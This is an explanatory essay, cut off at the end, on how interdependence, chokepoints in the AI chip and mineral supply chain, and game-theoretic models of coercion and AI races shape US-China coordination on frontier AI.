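# How interdependence among states, firms and other actors shapes international coordination on frontier AI

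## What interdependence means and who the actors in frontier AI are

On 16 November 2026 the US government issued a rule to restrict China's remote access to advanced American AI chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Three days later President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

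Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. Developers train and run these models with compute, the processing power supplied by specialised chips in data centres. Few organisations can afford enough compute to build a frontier model, which is why so much of the politics concerns chips. The US administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, whereas researchers use the single word "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* carried a White House statement that the two presidents had agreed on the administration's phrase in September 2026.

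Interdependence is a relation in which each side would bear costs if the exchange between them changed or stopped. The American political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye gave the idea its standard form in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), which emphasized these costs. A country that imports all its oil depends more on the next shipment than a country that spends the same amount on imported furs and perfume. Keohane and Nye called contact without significant costs interconnectedness. Their definition requires neither mutual benefit nor an even balance, so two states can be interdependent even if one has far more to lose and both wish they were not.

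### Sensitivity and vulnerability

Suppose two countries run their tax offices and hospital records on a model that a foreign company serves over the internet. If the company cuts both countries off at the same time, work stops in both. They have about the same sensitivity, which is how quickly and badly a change elsewhere hurts a country before it has altered its policies.

Six months later, the country with data centres and engineers has moved its offices to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's further consent. The replacement is somewhat worse, but it works. The other country had no data centres and cannot get a licence to buy chips, so its clerks still do the work by hand. Its vulnerability, the cost that remains after it has adapted as far as it can, is much higher. Keohane and Nye used oil as their example. Of two countries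 importing the same share of their petroleum, the one with no domestic source is more vulnerable. Kenneth Waltz, later their best-known critic, had already drawn much the same distinction in *The Myth of National Interdependence* (1970), a book chapter on trade and investment.

Vulnerability is the harder of the two to observe. Anyone can look up a country's share of foreign cloud services, but the cost of replacing them is a guess until somebody has to try. Governments can lower that cost in advance, which seems to be what US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had in mind after the Shenzhen meeting. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says that the United States does not want to decouple its economy from China's, only to "de-risk". De-risking keeps the exchange that decoupling would end, and tries to make its loss bearable.

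How much exposure should a government accept? Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat this as a small optimisation problem. Let O, a number between 0 and 1, stand for how open a country's AI sector is to foreign partners, models and cloud services. Openness brings benefits that grow more and more slowly, g ln(1 + kO), and an exposure cost that grows in proportion, pO. The government puts weight α on self-reliance, 1 − α on the benefits of openness and λ on risk. It does best where the last bit of openness brings as much as it costs:

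(1 − α)gk / (1 + kO) = λp, so that O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k,

as long as the answer falls between 0 and 1. Openness should shrink as exposure gets costlier. It should reach zero only if the cost outweighs even the first gains from foreign contact. The weak spot is p, which the model takes as fixed. In practice p is partly another government's decision, and that government can raise it after the country has already opened up.

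### How well the theory fits frontier AI

Keohane and Nye called the far end of their scale complex interdependence. It has many channels of contact between societies, no fixed ranking of issues, and little use of military force. They defined it as the opposite of realism, the school of thought in which states are the actors that matter, security is always the top priority, and force is the decisive instrument. Both were ideal types, and Keohane and Nye expected most real relationships to fall between them. A post on the scholarly blog Duck of Minerva, written after Nye's death, recommends the framework partly because it allows for tension between states without assuming that their relations consist only of tension.

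The actors in frontier AI are connected through many channels. Keohane and Nye counted formal dealings between governments, direct dealings between parts of different governments, and dealings between private parties. The case of Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, shows the last two. Megaspeed provides Chinese firms with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and US authorities are investigating whether it diverted advanced chips made by the American company Nvidia to China. ABC News reports that Commerce Department agents and Singaporean law enforcement inspected Megaspeed together in June 2025. An example of the formal channel is Trump and Xi's agreement in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety. The US government also did not act as one body. The Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls (legal rules that forbid or license the sale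 of a technology abroad) said when it announced the November chip rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS, 2026). Bessent had complained the week before that Commerce was late in restricting Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed.

It is also unsettled whether security measures take priority over a trade truce, as a realist would expect. According to ABC News, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back the Megaspeed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump was guessing at Lutnick's motives, so the remark proves little about what happened, but he evidently found it plausible that the truce had come first, and he said he understood both sides. The broader rule nevertheless came out on the day Trump made these remarks and left for Asia, so in that case the security measure went ahead despite the truce.

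The idea that force plays only a minor role fits frontier AI badly. According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, an agreement they would not need if AI had no military uses. AsiaOne reports that Bessent also argued that American laboratories must keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks. Singh and Sengupta note that American firms design most of the advanced AI chips, while factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. The supply of compute would therefore be at stake in a war over Taiwan, which Beijing claims and has not ruled out taking by force.

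How well Keohane and Nye's theory fits therefore depends on the pair of countries. It fits the United States and Japan fairly well. American lawmakers want to use legal and economic pressure to compel allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match US restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. For the United States and China, the theory explains a good deal about who talks to whom and about what, but less about how far either side will let the other catch up.

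### Harmony, cooperation and discord

Interdependence does not guarantee agreement. Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) distinguishes cooperation from harmony. In harmony, the policies each government follows for its own reasons, ignoring everyone else, already help the others reach their goals, so there is nothing to negotiate. When those policies get in the others' way, governments cooperate if they adjust them and make them more compatible. If no government tries to adjust, or the attempt fails, the result is discord.

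Under this definition, cooperation requires a conflict or at least the prospect of one. It can also harm outsiders. Keohane recalled Adam Smith's hostility to the guilds, whose members cooperated at their customers' expense. Two AI companies that agreed to keep their prices up would be cooperating in the same sense.

The categories distinguish between AI policies in ways that official language doesn't. A government that repairs flaws in widely used software for its own protection also protects its rivals. This is harmony, and it requires no diplomacy. The chip restrictions are discord because each government sees the other's policy as an obstacle and blames the other for it. The understanding on military AI is harder to classify. It is cooperation if either military has changed its plans because of it. If both always meant to keep a human in charge of major operations, the presidents have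 described a harmony that already existed, which may still be reassuring. The public evidence doesn't show which is the case. Bessent described a specific agreement on military decisions, while Xinhua reported only Xi's general call for AI to stay under human control. The two leaders plainly disagreed on rules for the industry, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

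Interdependence gives each government more ways to hurt the other through its own domestic choices, and so more to quarrel about. It also increases what they could gain by adjusting those choices.

### The realist objection

Realists doubt that there is much interdependence. "Interdependence is low and, if anything, is on the decrease", Waltz wrote, comparing the world of 1970 with the European states before the First World War, which traded with and invested in one another far more heavily relative to their size. In his view, a few large powers had since become more independent and many small ones more dependent. He added that peace did not need even the limited interdependence that remained. The outbreak of war in 1914 is a stronger argument against relying on interdependence for peace than the trade and investment figures, since those closely tied economies fought anyway. A later realist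 essay, The National Interest's *Globalization and American Power*, grants that economic ties make war costlier and leaders less inclined to fight, but holds that they cannot abolish fear or the concern for national honour.

In reply, the political scientists Rosecrance and Stein defined interdependence and measured it in trade, investment, finance and politics. They found that dealings across borders had increased substantially. They also found that nationalism was growing and, less expectedly, that it encouraged some of those dealings as well as threatening them. They concluded that the world was poised between interdependence and nationalism, which corrects Waltz's view more than it refutes it.

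AI offers support for both sides. Washington and Beijing are each trying to create roughly the world Waltz described, with a few independent powers and many dependent states, and each wants to be one of the independent powers. Bessent said that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it may buy under licence, because it wants to build its own chip industry. He also thought China was "probably many years behind", though as an American official he has an interest in saying so. Singh and Sengupta argue against Waltz that even the leaders are not self-sufficient. The United States imports critical minerals, China relies on American semiconductor technology, and the European Union runs on American cloud providers. They conclude that no country can achieve complete AI sovereignty. That may be right for now, but present imports are evidence of sensitivity, while the dispute with Waltz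 is about vulnerability, which is better measured by how many years each side would need to replace what the other supplies.

Waltz's argument is strongest against people who expect trade to bring peace. Keohane and Nye claimed instead that unequal dependence is a source of power, and Waltz's world of independent great powers and dependent small states would have plenty of unequal dependence.

### Regimes and regime complexes

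States that cooperate repeatedly in one area of policy usually develop a regime, which is the set of formal or informal rules, norms and procedures they share in that area. A regime doesn't need a treaty or a headquarters. If the governments of countries with frontier developers regularly warned one another about dangerous model behaviour, and came to rely on those warnings, this practice would be part of a regime. Keohane thought that a dominant state helps to create regimes, but that they need not decay as quickly as its dominance.

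Early proposals for governing AI called for one central institution. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the UN Secretary-General supported the idea. Within a year the search for a single institution had faded, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which predicted a regime complex instead. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same area, with none in charge of the others. The one for climate policy includes a UN framework convention, a treaty on the ozone layer, a scientific panel, several funds, development banks, clubs of large emitters and a coalition of cities.

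This looseness lets governments choose members to suit the problem and start with non-binding commitments where a treaty would take years or never be agreed. The Carnegie Endowment also warns that nobody is responsible for gaps and duplication, and that a government that dislikes one forum can turn to another or found a rival, which strategic adversaries are especially prone to do.

### The actors

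States sign international agreements, but they control only part of what an agreement on frontier AI would have to cover. Private companies develop most advanced systems and, as the Carnegie Endowment said in 2024, share too little information about them. Scientists and international bodies depend on that information to judge the risks. The companies depend on governments for permission to export and on a few suppliers for chips.

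Middle powers rank below the two leading states, the United States and China, but have enough wealth, market size or technology to affect AI policy abroad. Money alone doesn't free them from dependence. In Singh and Sengupta's model, a country's control over its own AI models rises with its direct spending on them and with its data multiplied by its compute, so a country with rich data and no chips gets nothing from the second term. For the same reason, suppliers of a single input can matter out of proportion to their size, and some states appear in more than one role in the table below.

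| Actor | What it controls | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Leading chip designs, the largest cloud providers, many frontier developers, export licences | Minerals and chip manufacturing from abroad, foreign customers |
| China | Much of the world's mineral refining, its own AI laboratories, a very large market | Advanced chips and the tools to make them |
| Suppliers of key inputs (Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan, mineral exporters) | Chip factories, chipmaking machines, raw materials | Buyers, foreign designs and, for some of them, military protection |
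| Middle powers (the European Union acting as a bloc, India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others) | Market access, regulation, capital, energy, sites for data centres | Frontier models, chips, cloud services |
| AI companies | The models themselves, technical staff, knowledge of what the models can do | Compute, electricity, capital, export permission, users abroad |
| Scientists | Expertise, credible assessments of risk, contacts across borders | Access to models and data, funding, freedom to travel and publish |
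| International bodies (the United Nations and its agencies, the OECD club of mostly rich economies) | Meeting places, shared texts and standards, legitimacy | Consent and money from states, information from companies |

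## How one-sided dependence turns into bargaining power

Suppose state A threatens to stop supplying something to state B unless B makes a concession. B's dependence gives A bargaining power if B needs the supply, can't replace it soon, and believes the threat. A must also be able to bear the lost sales and make its own firms obey.

During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States used Britain's financial dependence to press it to withdraw its troops from the canal. Traders were selling the pound, and Britain needed foreign currency to defend it. The United States threatened to sell pounds too, and to block emergency loans from its own treasury and the International Monetary Fund. Britain had no other lender of that size. The United States could carry out the threat with little harm to itself and without any private company's help. Britain gave in (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025, *Putting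 Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*).

### Where the chain breaks

Few cases are this clear-cut. If B's need is slight, it can do without. A poor country will concede a good deal to keep aid worth a fifth of its income, while a rich one would concede little for the same sum.

B may also find a replacement. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a US-led coalition stopped buying much of its oil and gas. Russia depended on its customers just as other countries depend on suppliers, but China and India kept buying, so the sanctions hurt less. Clayton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Withholding those machines puts pressure on China only as long as it cannot buy or build close substitutes.

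A also loses money from an embargo, because its firms lose a customer and may have to sell elsewhere for less. If that loss is larger than the concession is worth, A would rather keep selling, and B can work this out too. A may still go ahead with the embargo, because other countries that saw it back down would conclude that they could refuse too. A reputation for following through makes a threat believable even when carrying it out would look foolish in isolation.

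Governments seldom own what they threaten to withhold, so they rely on companies to withhold it. If exporters sell through subsidiaries or third countries, the target country keeps its supply, which is why American officials care where the chips in Megaspeed's data centres went. Governments can sometimes influence foreign companies too. The United States presses SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, to join its financial sanctions. It can also use its foreign direct product rule to stop companies abroad from selling China chips made with American equipment, as Foreign Affairs' *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) explains.

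For A to have bargaining power, B must expect A to cut off supply if B refuses A's demands and to keep supplying if B complies. If A will withhold the goods whatever B does, B has no reason to concede. Chip controls can therefore slow a rival without giving the government that imposes them any bargaining power. That government gains bargaining power only if it is willing to relax the controls in return for something.

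### Hirschman on large and small partners

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of how trade produces this kind of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He had in mind the economic pressure that Germany put on its neighbours before the Second World War. For example, if a small country with $20 billion of foreign trade and a large one with $500 billion trade $10 billion with each other, that is half of the small country's trade but 2 percent of the large one's. If this trade stops, both lose $10 billion of trade, but the small country must find new partners for half its trade.

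A large state can deliberately make small partners depend on it by steering its trade toward them and offering good terms. Better terms give those partners more to lose if the trade stops. Adam Smith thought free trade would run "in a great number of small channels", so nobody need fear the closing of any one of them. Hirschman did not believe free trade would remove the imbalance. Clayton and colleagues note that his remedy was to hand economic sovereignty to a multilateral institution.

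He also devised a measure of concentration, now called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It squares each partner's percentage share of a country's trade and adds up the results. A country that trades equally with five partners scores 2,000. One that does 80 percent of its trade with a single partner and 5 percent with each of four others scores 6,500. A country with only one partner scores 10,000, the maximum. Competition authorities have since adopted the index to measure how concentrated a market is.

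The trade balance, which governments often look at, is a poor guide to bargaining power. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) computes how much countries could hurt each other by cutting trade, accounting for the harm to both sides and for buyers switching suppliers where they can. Erasing the trade imbalance between two countries hardly changes the imbalance of power between them. Across a wide range of regressions, the trade balance added a median of 0.001 to the explained variance in power. Trade shares can also mislead, since they don't show how easily a country could replace a supplier. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (2026) therefore separates dependence from risk, and estimates risk by simulating the removal of links from the world supply chain.

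### Hubs, chokepoints and panopticons

Hirschman's argument concerns pairs of countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines networks, such as those that carry payments and data. Many networks grow unevenly because newcomers connect to the nodes that already have the most connections. A few hubs then carry most of the traffic, and many of them are in the United States or a handful of other countries. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network for a bargaining advantage.

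A state can use a hub in two ways. The chokepoint effect is the power to deny others access. It requires a hub that users can't easily route around and an operator able to shut particular users out. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate, is the power to gather information from what passes through the hub. The operator must be able to read the traffic, and the state must have a legal way to get the operator's records. This effect can work even if other hubs exist, as long as the people of interest keep using this one. For both effects, a state gains little from having the hub on its soil unless it has effective jurisdiction over the hub and courts or agencies that can compel the operator.

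Cutting users off limits a state's ability to monitor them. Once a state has cut a user off, it learns nothing more from that user's traffic, and others who fear the same treatment may leave before the state can monitor them.

In AI, both effects are strongest when a company serves a model over the internet, since it can usually see what its customers ask and can suspend their accounts. A company that sells chips can refuse further orders but learns little about what the buyer computes. The developer of an open-weight model can neither monitor nor cut off anyone who has already downloaded it.

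*The Illusion of Controls*, published three months after the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, argues that semiconductors show how hard it is to weaponise interdependence, especially in supply chains. The argument has some merit, because a buyer that expects restrictions can stockpile chips, which it cannot do with future bank transfers. But a stockpile only delays the effect of restrictions, since the chips fall behind the frontier as they age.

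*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) raises a different objection. It argues that Farrell and Newman explain why states with hubs have leverage, but derive the target's response from its place in the network and leave out its internal politics. Two equally dependent governments may well respond differently to the same threat if one answers to exporters who want the dispute settled and the other gains votes by defying a foreign power.

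Farrell and Newman's 2019 article drew its main cases from American practice in counterterrorism and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Weaponized World Economy*, argues that the United States had used chokepoints in finance, information and technology on its own for more than two decades, but that other powers now had chokepoints too. Washington was finding out "what it is like to have others do unto it" as it had done to them. The article dates the change to the "framework deal" that Washington announced with China in June 2025, by which time China was restricting exports of critical minerals. This revision weakens the original theory's claim that the shape of networks produces lasting imbalances between states, because a country at the edge of the payments network can still control an input that the country at its centre needs.

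### When a target complies

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn the chain of conditions into a model. One state, which they call the hegemon, can threaten foreign firms or governments with the loss of inputs it controls. Let V be what the target earns with access, V₀ what it earns without, and T the cost of doing what the hegemon asks. The target complies as long as

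V − T ≥ V₀.

The hegemon's power is the gap V − V₀, the most its demands can cost the target before the target prefers to walk away. If a bank earns 100 with access to American payment services (V) and 70 without it (V₀), it will accept demands that cost it up to 30 and refuse any that cost more. The demands could be for payments or for a promise to stop dealing with Iran.

The hegemon loses least when it carries out such threats against single firms. Cutting off one bank among thousands barely hurts it, so each bank has reason to take the threat seriously even if a threat against the whole country would be a bluff. American secondary sanctions work this way, because foreign companies must comply or stop doing business with the United States.

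A hegemon can also tie several relationships together. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), a borrower that cheats one supplier loses them all. The paper's main example is China's Belt and Road Initiative, which combines loans with construction and trade. A government that defaulted would lose trade as well as credit, so China can safely lend it more and ask for political concessions in return. The government accepts the concessions to get the larger loan and is still better off than it would be without the hegemon, unlike the target of a threat that only takes something away.

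How wide is the gap between V and V₀? That depends on how much of an input the hegemon controls and how well other suppliers can fill in. Economists describe the second part with the elasticity of substitution, s. If one supplier's version becomes 1 percent dearer relative to another's, buyers' purchases of it fall by about s percent relative to the other. For a set of versions with prices pᵢ and weights aᵢ that reflect their usefulness, the standard price index is

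P = (Σ aᵢ pᵢ^(1−s))^(1/(1−s)).

Each supplier's share of spending equals its term divided by the whole sum. If a supplier with share w disappears, a fraction 1 − w of the sum is left. The index is therefore multiplied by

(1 − w)^(−1/(s−1)),

provided that s is greater than 1 and the other suppliers keep their prices. No shop displays this price. It measures what the target would have to spend, buying only from the remaining suppliers, to get the same use out of the input as before. With s = 3 the exponent is −1/2, so losing a supplier with 90 percent of the input multiplies the index by 1 divided by the square root of 0.1, or about 3.2.

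| Share lost (w) | s = 1.78 | s = 3 | s = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 7.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 19 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 99% | about 370 | 10 | 2.5 |

These multiples are illustrative, and none is an estimate for AI chips. Clayton and colleagues use 1.78 for financial services and 6 for goods, and 3 is a value in between.

Power rises steeply as a supplier approaches monopoly. With s = 3, raising a supplier's share from 90 to 99 percent adds more to the multiple than raising it from zero to 90 percent. This also means that a buyer can protect itself by shifting a small part of its purchases. If it moves a tenth of them to another supplier, reducing the dominant supplier's share from 90 to 80 percent, the multiple drops from 3.2 to 2.2. Clayton and colleagues argue that for a small or medium-sized economy, an alternative provider with 10 percent of the market is enough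 to withstand much of the pressure. The new provider gains much less power than the old one loses, because a 10 percent share gives hardly any.

Good substitutes remove most of a supplier's power even if it keeps its share. At a 90 percent share, raising s from 3 to 6 cuts the multiple from 3.2 to 1.6, which removes nearly three quarters of the increase above 1. When s falls toward 1, even a supplier with a small share can do enormous damage, because nothing else can replace what it provides.

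Clayton and colleagues used trade and production data for 2019 to estimate how much the United States and China could hurt other countries in this way. They assumed that buyers could switch suppliers but had no time to build new industries. Nearly all of China's power came from manufactured goods. Finance was an important source of American power, especially when allies joined in, because the United States and its allies often supply more than 80 or 90 percent of a country's imported financial services. A ranking by spending would have missed this because most countries spend little on financial services. The main calculation puts chips, minerals and every other good into one category, so it cannot show the importance of a single indispensable input.

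### Measured chokepoints in the AI supply chain

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used Hirschman's index to measure how concentrated each layer of the supply chain was as of July 2026. US agencies call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800.

| Layer | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 |
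| High-bandwidth memory, stacked beside AI chips | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 |

Concentration rises from the finished model back toward the physical inputs. The figures come from government statistics, industry bodies and market researchers, and Akimitsu grades each one by how directly someone observed it. Where a source lumps small producers together, Akimitsu leaves their squared shares out of the sum, so the index is a lower bound. The least reliable figure is the one for models, because it comes from traffic on a single platform, OpenRouter, which routes users' requests to many developers' models.

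The table mixes firms with countries, but the distinction matters for coercion because a government can give orders to every firm under its jurisdiction. Frontier models are also highly concentrated when counted by developers' nationality. That index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to a provisional 5,539 in 2026, roughly what two countries with equal shares would produce. A customer who can choose among a dozen competing companies may still depend on a decision made in Washington or Beijing.

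A high score doesn't prove that a supplier has power over any particular country. The w in the price formula is the supplier's share of that country's purchases, which may differ from its share of the world market, and the index does not measure s. Akimitsu answers that each layer is a single step for which users have no substitute. This is convincing for lithography at present, but much less so for models, where switching can take only an afternoon.

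When an input makes up a small share of a product's cost, even a large rise in its price may add little to that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a tenfold rise in its price would make the chip less than 1 percent more expensive. But a factory whose chips require gallium can't make them without it. Akimitsu concludes that the danger at such chokepoints is the loss of supply, and that higher prices are a minor matter. Statistics on the value of trade therefore tend to understate this kind of leverage.

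Most of these chokepoints depend more on where industry was built than on where minerals are found. China refines 79 percent of the world's cobalt but has only 1.3 percent of the reserves. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese material arrived. Clayton and colleagues show why a state might want this to happen. Subsidised exports discourage other countries from building their own industries, and once those industries are too small to compete, threatening to stop exports gives the exporter leverage. Hirschman's large state uses the same strategy when it offers good terms to partners who will later find it hard to leave. But industry can also build capacity elsewhere. One assessment that Akimitsu cites put the gallium recoverable from existing bauxite and zinc processing at five times current production.

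### How using leverage wears it out

The bank that earned 100 with access and 70 without had to tolerate demands worth up to 30. If its government helps build a domestic payment system that would let it earn 90 without access, the most anyone can demand from it falls to 10. Countries have a reason to build such alternatives as soon as they expect threats, before anyone has carried one out.

In the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' model, every government bans the foreign service, and the hegemon is left with no power. Governments do this because the hegemon would take the entire gap between V and V₀, leaving each country no better off than if it had relied on its home alternative all along. Using the foreign service would only keep the home one small and weak. Each departure also makes the shared system less useful to the countries that remain, which encourages them to leave too.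 All countries other than the hegemon end up poorer than they would have been if nobody could make threats. Clayton and colleagues call complete separation an extreme outcome of a stripped-down model. Their general version predicts only that countries will move away from whatever the hegemon controls.

*Geoeconomic Pressure* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2025) used large language models to search a large body of corporate texts for signs that governments were applying pressure and that firms were reacting. It found that firms hit by tariffs mostly changed their prices, while firms hit by export controls were disproportionately likely to invest in research and development, as one would expect of companies trying to replace what they can no longer buy. But investing in research is not the same as having a working substitute, and companies may overstate in these texts what they go on to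 do.

Allies also have a motive to hedge, because they often depend on the same supplier as the target and can imagine being targeted next. Even a modest second source removes much of a near-monopolist's power, so a small hedge gives an ally substantial protection. Hedging weakens the hegemon, because an ally that stops taking part in its threats becomes an alternative supplier for the next target. A coalition whose share of supply falls from 90 to 80 percent loses far more than a ninth of its leverage. Countries that a great power is courting can go further and change sides. When the United States withdrew its funding for Egypt's Aswan dam during the Cold War, President Nasser moved closer to the Soviet Union.

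When a hegemon imposes an embargo, its own firms lose sales, and with them some of the revenue and scale that kept them ahead. The embargo also shields the target's producers from foreign competition in their home market, as a ban on imports would. The harm to the hegemon's firms is smaller while other customers are waiting to buy their products, and it grows as that unmet demand shrinks.

None of this happens quickly. A new mine takes a decade or more to go from discovery to first production, including four or five years of construction. A government that believes the next few years will settle who leads in AI might reasonably use its leverage now, knowing it won't last, but this would be a serious mistake if the race turned out to be long.

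In Clayton and colleagues' basic model, a hegemon that commits to taking only a small part of what its customers gain does better than one that takes all it can, because the customers stay. The customers are better off too. Clayton and colleagues see this as a reason for powerful states to found international organisations and accept rules, even rules that bind nobody else. The result assumes a single hegemon that can't break its promise. A government that can revoke an export licence overnight will find such a promise hard to make, and its customers may keep building alternatives even while it shows restraint.

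## When mutual dependence makes an agreement hold

If two rivals agree to hold back on frontier AI, either can break the agreement, and no court can enforce it. Each will comply only as long as it expects to lose more than it gains by cheating.

### Which game the rivals are playing

Game theorists rank outcomes by payoffs. Each side gets R if both comply and P if both cheat. If only one side cheats, it gets T and the other gets S.

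In a prisoner's dilemma, the four possible payoffs are ranked T > R > P > S. If the rival complies, a player gets 5 (T) by cheating and 3 (R) by complying, to use example values. If the rival cheats, the player gets 1 (P) by cheating and 0 (S) by complying. So both cheat and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had complied. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, gives the example of a defence minister negotiating with their country's main rival over drones that can kill without human confirmation. The minister's country already flies prototypes. A verifiable limit would preserve rough parity and lower the risk of accidental escalation, but each country would rather keep building while the other stops.

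In a stag hunt, by contrast, the value of mutual restraint (R) is greater than the value of racing while the other side holds back (T). The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) classes the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) as a stag hunt because it considers the race dangerous even for the winner. Neither side wants to race if it is sure the other will hold back, but it may be hard to be sure. Suppose each side values mutual restraint at 5, racing alone at 3, racing together at 1 and holding back alone at 0. Restraint is then the better choice if the other side is more than one-third likely to hold back. If each side values holding back alone at −5 instead, that likelihood must exceed three-quarters.

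In a pure coordination game, the two sides only need to make the same choice. For example, two governments that want to read each other's reports of AI accidents need a common format, and almost any format will do. They may disagree over whose to adopt, but once they have adopted one, neither gains by abandoning it.

The kind of agreement the parties need depends on which game they are in. If they only need to settle on a common format, talking is enough. In a stag hunt, each side also needs evidence that the other is holding back. A prisoner's dilemma needs a penalty for cheating as well, since each side would rather cheat even if it were certain the other would comply.

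People can agree on the available choices and still disagree about which game describes them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the rivalry. A state that pauses alone becomes less secure. But if ψ is below 1, two equal states are also more secure under this formula when both race than when both pause. In that case, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if racing also brings a danger that the formula leaves out.

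In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players gain from an agreement to develop safely only if the danger is large enough. They choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Each player gets 2 per round if both are unsafe and 1 if both are safe, so without any danger neither would want an agreement. Game theorists call this Deadlock. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68(1 − p) each, where p is the chance that the accumulated risk wipes out a player's winnings. Mutual safety is better once p exceeds about 13 percent. Two governments that put the risk at 5 and 30 percent would therefore disagree about whether an agreement was worth negotiating.

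*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing toward superintelligence, where racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough relative to the prize, both pause. If neither does, both race, most readily when they are evenly matched. Between these extremes, the result can be a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause only if the other does, or a lopsided case in which the leader pauses while the laggard races on for a small chance of overtaking. When winning brings a smaller advantage, pausing becomes rational even if the catastrophe would be less severe. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The 15 percent figure is the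 authors' own reading of surveys in which researchers disagree widely.

### What cheating costs in a repeated game

Governments deal with each other repeatedly, which can make restraint rational even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two governments comply until one discovers that the other has cheated, and then both cheat forever. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next period relative to this one. A government has a low d if it is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon. Let L be the trade each government loses in every period after the discovery.

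Permanent compliance is worth R + dR + d²R + …, or R/(1 − d). A cheater gets T once and P − L in every later period, which is worth T + d(P − L)/(1 − d). Compliance is at least as good if

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P + L).

Suppose a government gets 5 if it cheats while the other complies (T), 3 if both comply (R) and 1 if both cheat (P). Without trade, it will keep its promise only if it values next period's payoff at least 0.50 times as much as this period's. That threshold falls to 0.25 if the cheater would lose trade worth 4 per period. Trade can thus hold a rather impatient government to its promise.

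If cheating goes undetected for k periods, the cheater collects T in each of them, and dᵏ must meet the threshold that previously applied to d. If each period is a quarter, a year of undetected cheating (k = 4) raises the threshold for d to 0.84 when L = 0.

| Gain from cheating alone (T) | Trade lost (L) | Threshold for d, seen after 1 period | Threshold for d, seen after 4 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
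| 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.985 |

The bottom two rows cover cases where a lead in AI might be decisive. As T grows and L stays fixed, the threshold approaches 1, and a trade loss that halved the threshold when T was small barely lowers it. To bring the threshold back to 0.50 at T = 100, L would have to be 95, nearly as much as the prize itself. Even this overstates the effect of trade, because the formula assumes that the victim can still retaliate, and a state whose lead really was decisive might never face retaliation.

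L also has to be large for both sides. If one side would lose 4 and the other only 0.5, their thresholds are 0.25 and 0.44, and the agreement is only as firm as the less dependent side's commitment. De-risking makes a country less vulnerable to coercion, but it also lowers that country's L, which gives its partner a reason to trust it less.

The threatened loss must also be credible. Ending trade hurts the victim as well as the cheater, and both would do better by reconciling. Levy and Barbieri (1999), in *Sleeping with the Enemy*, note that most liberal and realist theories assume that trade stops or shrinks sharply once states are seriously fighting. If governments expect to keep trading during a dispute over AI, the loss L is smaller than the trade figures suggest.

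### A race with a single prize

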